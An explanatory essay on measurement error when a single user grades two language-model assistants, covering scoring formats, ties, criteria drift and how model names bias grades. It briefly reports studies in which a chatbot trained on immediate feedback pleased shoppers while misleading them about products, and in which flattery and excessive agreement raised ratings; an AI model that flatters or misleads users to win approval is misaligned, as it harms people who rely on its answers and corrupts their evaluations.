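# Measurement error when one user grades language model answers

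## What a single user measures when grading model answers

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write text in reply to a prompt, and people who use them for work can usually choose among several. Public rankings compare models by their scores on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, or by the votes of large crowds. A user can also compare two models privately by giving both the same prompts and grading the answers. Measurement error is the difference between the grade the user records and the grade the answer should have received under a chosen standard. It can arise because the user is tired, has just read something brilliant, or trusts one company more than another. When two models are close in quality, these errors can determine which one scores higher.

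A user can learn from a private comparison what a public ranking may get wrong. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that a single overall quality score misrepresents users who favor different behavior in a model. It is harder to measure how far one person's ranking departs from the crowd's. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, built a separate ranking for each of 115 frequent voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. On average, these rankings correlated with the overall one at 0.43 under Elo ratings, a method from chess, and at 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model, which also estimates strength from wins and losses. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.) The figures probably overstate how much tastes differ, because the average voter sent 59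 distinct queries and 20 models make 190 possible pairs, so a given voter never compared most pairs and chance could have affected the rankings considerably.

### How users grade models now

Many people already run such comparisons informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, popularly called "vibe-testing". Of the 51 volunteers they surveyed, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Typical methods included trying tasks from their own work (73.5%), comparing outputs from different models (65.3%), and rerunning the same prompt to check the model's consistency (38.8%). About half (51.1%) improvise their prompts, and only 10.2% keep a consistent set. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with the person's own workflow (41%).

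The team also gathered 40 public comparison reports from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and technology news. Each report named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a qualitative verdict, often in terms such as "too robotic" or "easy to follow". The two sources give a fair picture of the method but don't show how common it is among users at large, because 94% of the survey respondents were AI experts or had another technical background, and the team picked the reports for variety. The questionnaire had no option for hiding the models' names or for grading the same answer twice, so the survey did not measure how many people take either precaution.

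### The user's question

For example, a user who works in a small office needs help with letters, summaries and spreadsheet problems, and can choose between two assistants, A and B. They collect prompts from their recent work, send each one to both assistants, and either score every answer from 0 to 10 or pick the better answer to each prompt.

The user wants to know how much good each assistant will do them from now on. This is the assistant's expected utility, a term from decision theory for the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. For this user, the expected utility of assistant A is the average value of A's answers over the tasks they will bring to it. The user can't observe this average, so they estimate it, using the collected prompts in place of future tasks and the grades in place of the answers' value.

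A careful grader who uses the wrong prompts will therefore measure the wrong thing. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote standard coding problems to suit four invented users and had AI judges pick the better answer from each user's point of view. For the invented beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of the original problems, 6% after a neutral rewording, and 77% after the problems were rewritten for that user. The size of the difference is doubtful because human graders often disagreed with the AI judges on the rewritten prompts, but the result is still a reason to be wary of using someone else's test questions.

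The choice between A and B depends only on the gap between their expected utilities. The user can estimate the gap by the paired difference, which is A's score minus B's score on the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. The win rate, the share of prompts on which the user prefers A's answer, gives another view of comparative value. The two can disagree, as in these invented scores:

| Prompt | A | B | Paired difference | Preferred |
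|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint letter | 9 | 4 | +5 | A |
| Meeting summary | 6 | 7 | −1 | B |
| Spreadsheet formula | 8 | 5 | +3 | A |
| Polite refusal | 6 | 7 | −1 | B |
| Press notice | 7 | 8 | −1 | B |

A leads by an average of 1.0 point, but its win rate is 40% because B is slightly better most of the time and occasionally much worse. The average difference is the closer estimate of expected utility if the step from 4 to 5 is worth as much to the user as the step from 8 to 9. The win rate doesn't depend on this assumption, but it counts narrow and wide preferences equally.

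### What a recorded grade contains

Each number in the table mixes three ingredients:

recorded grade = settled grade + bias + rater noise

The settled grade is the average the user would give an answer over many independent gradings, without knowing which model wrote it and with different answers around it each time. Suppose this average is 7 for one of A's summaries. The user knows that A wrote it and has heard a colleague praise A, so they add half a point without noticing. This half point is bias, and grading more prompts will not remove it, because all of A's answers get the same lift. The user's good mood adds another point, bringing the recorded grade to 8.5, but their mood tomorrow might have taken one off. This is rater noise, which has no fixed direction and tends to cancel over many grades.

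Errors affect the comparison between A and B only when they change the two grades by different amounts. If a user grades every answer half a point too high, the paired differences are still right, because the half point cancels in the subtraction.

Educational testing has long made a similar distinction. *An Approach to Mental Test Theory* (Lord, 2025), a much older paper that its publisher has reissued online, centers its theory on the "true score" and lists reasons an examinee's actual score could have been different, such as better sleep, calmer nerves or another guess. When a user privately compares assistants, it is the grader's condition, such as poor sleep, that may affect the scores instead.

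### Three things that could have gone differently

If the user repeated the whole exercise next month, the result could change because of rater noise and also because the prompts would be different. Last month's work may have been heavy on letters, which A writes well, and next month's may be mostly formulas. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. A user's recent prompts are only roughly a random draw, because they often come in clusters. Ten prompts from one project give less information about the pool than ten from ten projects.

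An assistant usually answers the same prompt differently each time, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of test questions. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, the variation between answers was typically larger when both models faced the same questions. The tests that Wang describes in detail are coding and mathematics problems, where one slip can turn a pass into a fail, and the balance may be different for letters and summaries.

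If two models answer different prompts, one may score higher because its prompts were easier. When both answer the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when the user subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt.

Finally, the user could have graded the same answers differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of personalized assistants, ten people judged pairs of answers to their own queries, then judged them again three days later, and preferred the same answer in only 51 of 75 cases. This variation is hard to isolate because people, as Wang remarks, cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a model can answer a prompt afresh as often as the user likes. Repeated gradings by a real user therefore only approximate the "many independent gradings" behind a settled grade.

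### Standard error and the 95% interval

Suppose the user repeated the comparison many times, each time with new prompts, new answers and in a different mood, and recorded the average paired difference. The averages would vary, perhaps from +1.0 to +0.4 to +1.3. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. In practice the user runs the comparison once and estimates the standard error from how much the paired differences vary from prompt to prompt. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. In an example from Wang, a model with an even chance of answering each of 100 true–false questions correctly will average 50 correct, give or take about 5, so a score of 52 from another model is no reason to think that model is better.

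A 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above. If the user repeated the comparison many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true average difference. An interval entirely above zero favors A, while one that includes zero leaves open which assistant is better.

That guarantee covers only random variation. Rater noise scatters the paired differences and widens the interval, but a steady bias toward A shifts the whole interval upward without changing its width. Adding prompts then narrows the interval around the wrong value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrates a related failure with AI models as graders. In Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value less and less often as the number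 of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of grader and instructions did not shrink. The choice of grader is not a source of error for a private user who wants only their own verdict, but a bias in their own grading also does not shrink as they add prompts.

### What "error" means when the user is the authority

Unlike a true–false question, a letter has no answer key, and only the user can say what it was worth to them. Their grade can still be wrong. If they give the same letter a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Thursday, and nothing else has changed, at least one of those grades is off.

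The user may not have had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form a judgment on the spot from whatever the situation brings to mind. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of AI answers, they found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Of 44 such contradictions, the team classed 25 as cases with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They had selected the 44 because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the split is little evidence of how often people contradict themselves. The greeting also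 shows a limit of averaging, since its mean score of 53 doesn't describe anything the rater cared about.

To call a grade wrong, the user needs a standard. Three are plausible: the average of repeated gradings, the judgment they would reach after checking and reflection, and how the answer worked out in use.

How an answer works out in use is the closest measure of what the user wants, and grades given on the spot can differ from it widely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with a chatbot's help. The shoppers had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask about them. One chatbot had been trained on immediate feedback and another on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. Right after deciding whether to buy, people rated the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. After the buyers learned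 whether the product met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. This is close to a worst case, since the shoppers could not check the facts and the first chatbot's training rewarded it for pleasing people in the moment. The risk is lower for someone grading a summary of a report they know well.

For everyday comparisons, though, results are scarce. Many answers have no clear outcome, or have one that arrives weeks later and depends on other people. A user comparing two drafts of a letter can send only one, and never learns how the other would have done.

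A user can check an answer and reflect on it right away, and doing so catches invented facts and broken formulas. But both are slow. Spending ten minutes checking each answer leaves time for far fewer prompts, and reflection has no natural end, because the user may change their mind again on a third reading.

The settled grade, which is the average of repeated gradings, is the working standard because a user can estimate how far their grades are from it just by grading some answers again and seeing how much the grades change. The standard doesn't require a fixed preference. Someone who would choose A's answer three times out of four has a weak preference for it, an interpretation that Ghafouri and colleagues accept when there are real considerations on both sides. The standard does assume that the user's needs stay the same between gradings. Some changes in people's responses are genuine,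 as *Same Person, Different Advice* notes about a survey that asked the same households about their attitudes to financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009, after the financial crisis.

Checking whether grades are consistent cannot reveal an error that the user makes every time. Suppose they read "helpful" as "full of information" when they need an answer they can act on. They will consistently overrate long, useless answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect such a misreading. These checks also miss an invented citation that the user never looks up. Messing makes the same distinction for AI graders, saying that repeated measurement tests reliability, while correctness needs outside evidence. A private user can get a little of that evidence by checking the facts in a handful of answers and noting how the ones they used turned out. Grading again without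 such evidence does not protect against the error. For example, if the shoppers had rated the first chatbot again before learning about the product, they would have had no new reason to lower their score.

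## Choosing a grading scale and fixing the criteria

Before grading anything, the user has to decide what to write down about each answer. They can give it a number, pick the better of two answers, add how much better it is, rank several answers, or tick off a checklist. Two of the five invented prompts would look like this in each format:

| Format | Complaint letter | Meeting summary | What the record leaves out |
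|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 | A 9, B 4 | A 6, B 7 | Preferences too small to move the score |
| Choice | A | B | The size of the preference |
| Choice with strength | A much better | B slightly better | How much "much" is worth |
| Ranking | A, then B | B, then A | The distance between neighbors |
| Checklist of four items | A passes 4, B passes 2 | A passes 3, B passes 3 | Anything not on the list |

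Scores record utility most directly because they give an average paired difference, but a coarse scale hides small preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people scored two answers on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, people still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

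A simple choice between two answers captures such preferences but not their size. Also recording how much better the chosen answer is recovers some of that information. In the HelpSteer2 data, slight preferences mostly went with a gap of one point in helpfulness, and strong ones nearly always with a gap of three or four. To average these labels, though, the user must assign each one a number. If A is much better on two prompts and B is slightly better on three, A comes out ahead only if "much better" counts more than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better".

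Different people also use the same grading words differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one company's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while another company's more often chose "slightly better". The team suspects the two groups were trained differently, though the second may also have had easier prompts. One person's use of "slightly" could also shift from month to month. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones when judgments were repeated.

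Ranking two assistants is the same as choosing between them. Ranking four settles all six pairs at once and rules out circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. People can produce circles when they judge pairs separately. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), qualified evaluators struggled to avoid them when the answers were complex and good. A ranking hides this problem because it imposes an order even when the user's preferences have none.

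A checklist shows why an answer did badly. The review *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a single overall score doesn't show this and is easily swayed by superficial cues, and that separately checkable criteria help with both problems. But simply counting passes gives a missing greeting the same weight as a wrong refund amount. Some items may also add nothing to the comparison. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats a criterion as defective if it fails to distinguish between answers, and "greets the customer" would be defective in this sense if both assistants always do so.

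### Ties and forced choices

When the user has no preference, a form that offers only "A" and "B" makes them record one anyway. Suppose that over 30 prompts they prefer A on 12 and B on 8, and are indifferent on 10. If they toss a coin for each tie, they add only noise, and A wins about 17 of 30, or 57%. If they instead pick the longer answer, and A is always longer, they add a bias, and A wins 22 of 30, or 73%.

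Offering a "no preference" option reduces false preferences, but less than one might expect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, asked consumers to compare chips, orange juices and cookies, and included pairs of supposedly identical samples. A majority reported a preference within the identical pairs despite having the option to report none. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call this effect well established. In Kim's experiment, people showed slightly fewer false preferences when they rated how much they liked each sample, and the fewest on a six-point scale, because it had the fewest categories. A coarse scale therefore suppresses small real preferences as well as false ones. Two model answers almost always differ in wording, so a reader has more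 differences on which to base a false preference than a taster comparing two cups of the same juice.

If ties are forbidden, a single user's one vote per pair can't show that they were indifferent. The HelpSteer2 team forbade ties to stop people from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences, but it had three to five people judge most pairs. A pair with no clear winner showed up as disagreement, and the team could drop the 22% of pairs whose combined preference rounded to zero.

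Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forcing a rater to pick one option loses information when the rater finds more than one reasonable. In their simulations of choosing an AI judge, one rating per item worked as well as three forced ones if the form had an option for such cases, such as "maybe" between "yes" and "no". A private user might save fewer ratings this way, but adding the option takes them no extra effort.

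The user also needs a way to record that both answers failed. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets voters pick either answer, declare a tie or call both bad, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). A private user should add a separate "cannot judge" option, because two bad answers are evidence that neither assistant can do the task, while an answer the user can't assess is missing data.

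The result then depends on how the user counts ties. In the example, A wins 60% if the user drops the ties and 57% if each tie counts as half a win. Under the strict definition of the win rate, A has only 40%, which can look like a loss unless B's 27% is also shown. Lee (2026) drops ties in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* to get a best case for telling two models apart, and finds that other ways of counting them shrink the apparent lead. For expected utility, the user should keep ties as paired differences of zero, because future work will also include tasks on which the models tie.

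Studies differ on whether ties occur mostly between closely matched models. Lee finds them concentrated where voters are split nearly evenly between two models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets were ties, with almost no link to how close the models' overall ratings were. Ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy prompts, and on prompts with an objective answer. Both results can hold because Lee measures closeness by a pair's direct votes, while Tang and Zhang use overall ratings. A user who records many ties may have easy prompts. If those prompts are typical of their work, the choice of assistant matters little for most of it.

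### How far ratings and rankings agree

The grading format can change which model comes first. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries both rate and rank the same conversations. All of them had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Each person tried four models: an ordinary Llama model, a version trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings, a version also adjusted to that person's own ratings, and a Llama model with a description of the person in its instructions.

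Each participant did four trials on different subjects, such as a controversial issue or their own emotional wellbeing. In each trial they typed one prompt, saw four replies under labels such as "Model A", and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the team recorded as 0 to 100. The team randomized the models' positions on the screen, but participants gave first place to the model in the last position 28.6% of the time instead of the expected 25%.

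To compare the formats, the team converted each person's four ratings into an order and checked it against the ranking that the person gave in the same trial. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. Four models make six pairs, and for each pair the two orders either agree or disagree about which model is better:

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / 6

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for random ones. If five pairs agree and one disagrees, tau is 4/6, or 0.67. The average in PRISM-X was 0.57, which means that about 4.7 of the six pairs agreed on average if no ratings were tied. The top-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance.

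Kirk and colleagues call this "human self-consistency", but people made the two judgments in different formats in one sitting, whereas a retest would have them judge the same material in the same format on another occasion. The mismatches therefore combine careless errors with any real difference between rating and ranking. People may also have remembered their first judgment, which would have made the second more similar. A user therefore can't learn from these figures how often their own choices would flip.

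The slider did detect a difference that the ranking missed. People rated the individually adjusted model 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's ratings, while the gap in how often each ranked first was small enough to be chance. A single user with a few dozen prompts couldn't detect a difference that small, so they gain little from a 100-point scale, and a 0–10 scale is a reasonable compromise.

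The user can get most of the benefit of both formats by scoring each answer and then noting which one they would rather have received, as the HelpSteer2 annotators did. If they give both answers a 7 but prefer A's, the scale is too coarse for that difference. If they give A an 8 and B a 6 but prefer B's, their criteria probably leave something out. They should decide beforehand to compare the assistants by score, or they may be tempted to use whichever record favors the assistant they like.

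### When a liking for length is an error

In the opening choice of each PRISM-X trial, the odds that a person would pick a reply were 1.57 times as high for every extra 100 characters. Among four otherwise equal replies, people would pick one that was 100 characters longer about 34% of the time instead of 25%. The replies averaged between 262 and 355 characters depending on the model, so 100 characters was roughly a third of a reply. Adding 100 characters to a two-page letter would presumably matter much less.

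Longer replies may get higher ratings because they contain more of what people want. When the team compared conversations of equal length, concrete and tailored content raised ratings most. Flattery and excessive agreement also raised ratings, by about half as much, even though they do the user little good.

The right length for an answer can be a matter of taste. Annotators often differed over it in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why they disagree. Length can also mislead graders. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a case in which evaluators gave more weight to apparent effort and length than to factual accuracy.

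Grading again can't reveal a consistent preference for useless length, so the user needs to test for it by marking the parts of an answer they would use. If they would cut a 600-word letter to 200 words before sending it, the other 400 words waste their time and should lower the grade. But a long explanation of a spreadsheet formula may cover a case that comes up next week, and then the extra length is useful.

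*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive and long-winded answers swayed AI judges more when the judges chose between two answers than when they scored each one. People may not react the same way, but this finding is a small additional reason to score each answer before choosing between them.

### Criteria drift

Graders can change their criteria as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift" after watching nine professionals grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, or reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also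 gave bad grades to outputs they thought acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Hour-long sessions with nine people can show that drift happens, but not how large it is over weeks. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 annotators for longer. Each one read 30 conversations in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and labeled the techniques used from a list of 20. They then labeled about 175 other conversations over two weeks, and finally relabeled the original 30 from scratch.

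On average, the annotators kept 65% of their original labels for each technique. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so they had not become stricter or more generous overall. They used the broad label "Liking" 25% less and the more specific "Labeling" 46% more. They also worked faster, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5.

Some of the changed labels are ordinary rater noise, and the study had no group that repeated the task without the practice in between. The shift from broad to specific labels is better evidence of a change in standards, because random slips should not favor the specific ones. The change may have been an improvement, since AI models trained on the later labels did slightly better at predicting the labels on the other conversations. Even an improvement causes trouble if it comes halfway through a user's comparison of assistants,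 and the user's growing confidence makes the change harder to notice.

### Writing and freezing the criteria

The user can go through much of the drift before the grades count by practicing on about ten prompts that will not enter the comparison. Grading both assistants' answers to these prompts gives about 20 answers, the minimum that one of Shankar's participants thought everyone should read first. That number is one person's hunch, but the two participants who graded answers before choosing criteria found doing so very useful.

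After practicing, the user writes three or four criteria. For office letters, these might be correct facts, a clear request, a tone they would sign their name to, and no unnecessary length. A longer list is hard to use. Three of Shankar's nine participants had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind while giving one overall grade. The user can drop a criterion that every practice answer meets, unless failing it would be serious, and can check word counts with a word processor.

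Next, they fix the scale by saving a practice answer for a low, a middle and a high score, each with a written reason. For a letter that would take 20 minutes to write unaided, the three might be:

| Score | Saved example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong order number, no request for a refund | Only the outline is usable; saves about 4 minutes |
| 5 | Correct, but twice too long and with a poor opening | Needs heavy editing; saves about 10 minutes |
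| 9 | Correct and clear, with one awkward sentence | Nearly ready to send; saves about 18 minutes |

Tying the points to time saved makes the steps roughly equal in value, which the average paired difference requires. Here a lead of 1.0 point means about two minutes saved per letter. An error that reaches a customer can do far more harm than the time needed to fix it suggests, so the user can add a rule, such as a maximum score of 3 for any answer with a wrong figure. The user should take the saved examples from both assistants and remove the names. If all the high examples come from A, the user may start giving answers high scores for sounding like A.

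When the real grading starts, the user checks facts before judging style. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) worked under a similar rule, judging correctness first and using length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. For a letter, the user compares names, dates and amounts with the original documents before judging the prose.

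From then on, the user keeps the criteria fixed and writes new ideas in a note for the next comparison. If a criterion turns out to be plainly wrong, they change it and regrade every answer they have already graded. When they grade both answers to a prompt together, a general rise in strictness mostly cancels out in the paired difference, but a new criterion doesn't. If they start to penalize length at prompt 16 and A is the wordier assistant, they will have graded A's first 15 answers more leniently than the rest. Regrading 60 answers at three minutes each takes three hours, whereas grading the 20 practice answers takes one. The user must also make any change before learning which model wrote which answer, because afterwards they could choose the criterion that lets their favorite win.

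A user's standards can still shift between one comparison and the next, for instance when a new model comes out six months later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrected for this by having participants rate the same control idea in both rounds, then subtracting each person's change on that idea from their later ratings. A user can make the same correction by regrading saved examples. If the old 5s now look like 4s, the user has become about a point stricter and should add a point to the new scores before comparing them with the old ones. This requires several examples, because rater noise alone could move a single grade by a point.

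## How knowing the model's name changes a grade

Even with fixed criteria, the user can grade one assistant more leniently than the other. If the user knows that A wrote a letter, their opinion of A can affect the grade in several ways.

Expectations change what a grader notices. A reader who expects a good letter notices its neat opening more than the cliché in its second paragraph. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, that used short statements to raise or lower what people expected of a suggestion. People rated equally good suggestions higher when they expected more of them. They tended to make this adjustment unconsciously, so resolving to be fair may not do much to prevent it.

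Users may also grade a model more favorably out of loyalty. Someone who pays for A every month, or who persuaded their office to buy it, has a reason to want A to win. There is little evidence of how much a subscription by itself affects grades, and it could lower A's grades if paying customers demand more.

Finally, trust can make the user read less critically. A user who trusts A more might check every date in B's summary but skim A's. Participants in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) often took an AI's wrong answers to be right, and sometimes doubted their own judgment when they disagreed with it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who are supposed to check a model's verdicts gradually start agreeing with them. Both papers describe trust in AI generally. A user who trusts both assistants equally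 will miss mistakes in both sets of answers, so trust distorts the comparison only if they trust one assistant more.

### A constant advantage or selective scrutiny

Suppose the user takes 1.5 points off everything B writes. In the five invented prompts from the start, where A led by 1.0 point on average but B was one point better on three prompts, A's average lead rises to 2.5 points and its win rate rises from 40% to 100%. If the user takes off only half a point, A's average lead rises to 1.5 points and its win rate stays at 40%. A constant deduction raises A's average lead by the same amount whatever the prompts are, but it changes the win rate only through prompts where the two grades were close.

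Selective scrutiny gives one assistant an undeserved lead that grows with the number of mistakes. Suppose both assistants make a factual mistake in one answer out of five, and each mistake should lower the grade by 4 points. The user finds all of B's mistakes but only half of A's. B then loses 0.8 points on average and A loses 0.4, which gives A an undeserved lead of 0.4. On harder prompts, where both make a mistake in half of their answers, the lead grows to 1.0. It disappears on prompts that neither gets wrong. The user could easily conclude that A is better at hard tasks, although both make equally many mistakes. They also can't correct for this lead by subtracting a fixed number, as they could with a constant advantage if they knew its size.

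Published studies don't clearly show which pattern is more common. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that people gave writing lower grades when they knew an AI had helped with it, and that the grades often varied more. A constant deduction would have lowered the grades without spreading them out. But the extra spread may have come from some raters minding the AI's help more than others, which can't happen when one user does all the grading.

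### The same passages under different labels

The clearest measurement of a label's effect on a choice between two texts comes from a study of literary style. For *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026), Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, the French writer Raymond Queneau's book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a rival version of each passage in the same style. They ran the experiment in 2025 with 556 people, who each saw five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the style. They randomly assigned participants to see no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

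| Labels on the two passages | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appears to be human work | 61.5% |

Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 percentage points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. The passages were the same each time, so the 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels comes from moving the human label from one passage to the other.

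This experiment compared human labels with AI labels, not one model's name with another's, and the human label also named an admired author. A user who compares two assistants knows that a machine wrote both answers, so a general dislike of machine writing would lower both grades and mostly cancel out. Still, the result shows that a label can change which of two finished texts people prefer, even when they have both in front of them. *Label Effects* (2026), which tracked readers' eye movements, also found that people rely heavily on such labels when judging whether to trust a text.

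The effect of the label varied with the passage. One style, the lipogram, bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose that version, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human-written. These groups are too small to show that the human label made people less likely to choose it, but there is no sign that the label made them more forgiving of the mistakes. For a style called "Tactile", which has no such rule to check, the human label raised GPT-4's share by 33 percentage points, again in small groups. The model's name may therefore affect a grade less when the user can verify the criterion, such as a correct order number, than when the criterion is "good tone".

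Haverals and Martin also gave the task to AI models, which had to explain their choices. After the labels were swapped, the models often used the same criterion to support the other passage. This happened in 30% of cases where a model discussed rule-following both times, and in 9% of cases where it discussed clarity both times. The human participants gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people do this too. If they do, a user might praise A's long letter as thorough and fault B's as padded. A written rule about length would make that harder.

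### Telling people they have a better model

The obvious experiment for a private user would show people the same answer under different models' names, but there appears to be no published version with human graders. Users can hardly run it on themselves, because they would have to believe the false names.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write 30 short blog posts and then judge them all under correct or false author labels. Claude picked its own posts as best 60% of the time when they were labeled correctly, but 18% of the time when they were credited to Gemini. False labels changed how often a model's posts were picked as best by up to 50 percentage points, and changed quality ratings by up to 12. By contrast, the eight models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*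 (2026), which ranked answers to 200 medical questions, favored their own answers slightly less when they could see who had written each one. Both studies tested AI judges, so they don't show how large the effect is in people.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the private user's situation. Each of the 162 participants saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. The page described the model they actually had for a third of the participants, a better model for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. Everyone used their model to recreate an image, write to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

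Before they started, people who had seen a better model's page rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had seen a weaker model's page. This gap shows little more than that they believed the page. More interestingly, the gap narrowed but did not close after three tasks. People who had seen a better model's page were, on average, using a weaker model than the other group, because only the weaker models could be presented as a better one. Real differences in quality should therefore have pushed the ratings in the opposite direction.

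The description did not detectably change the quality of the finished work, which improved with the model's true strength. The work was scored by an AI judge, which agreed only loosely with human raters, but about as well as they agreed with one another. On the task with initials, people who thought they had a better model also handed in phrases about twice as close to the model's own wording. Less critical reading would produce this result, but they may also have contributed less of their own because they expected the model to do the task well.

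High expectations can also lower a model's grade. On the same task, people who expected a weaker model were more likely to feel it had exceeded their expectations. A user who unthinkingly grades answers against their expectations will therefore mark down the assistant with the better reputation. Comparing each answer with the saved examples for scores of 2, 5 and 9 helps prevent this, because the examples are the same for both assistants.

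Each participant used only one model and then rated it as a whole. A user who scores individual answers side by side can compare them directly, so the name may matter less. The page also showed the model's capability scores, and Morabito and colleagues did not separate the effect of the scores from that of the name.

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), Klesel and Messer left out brand names and offered people two versions of an invented model, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both versions ran on the same OpenAI model. Among the 173 people who also saw an energy label, the 68 who chose the efficient three-star version were less satisfied than the rest (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The stars may have caused the difference, but people chose their own version, and those who care about energy use may be harder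 to please.

In an older study, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was adapting the system to help. Those who believed this expected to do better, and they still thought so after finishing the puzzles.

Some labels have no lasting effect. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants had less faith in the good intentions of the model labelled Chinese, but no less faith in its competence. The debate persuaded them about as much under either label, and there was no reliable difference in how objective they found the chatbot. Participants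 did not grade the answers, and neither name had a track record, so a familiar name could still matter more. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a bias people admit to beforehand will persist once they read the text.

### The dispute over GPT-5 and GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including the popular GPT-4o. Users complained at once, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes several grievances. Some people had lost a working routine, or suspected that ChatGPT now sent their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o's personality, and in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited the model with helping them through depression.

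At least some of the backlash was about things other than the answers. A study of the later campaign to keep the model, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found expressions of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Paying customers in particular objected to losing the right to choose their own tools. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the backlash as grief over a lost companion rather than a reasoned judgment that the new model was less able. The posts can't settle this because everyone who wrote them knew which model they were discussing. A blind test wouldn't address complaints about broken routines or lost choice, which could be fair even if GPT-5's answers were better in every way.

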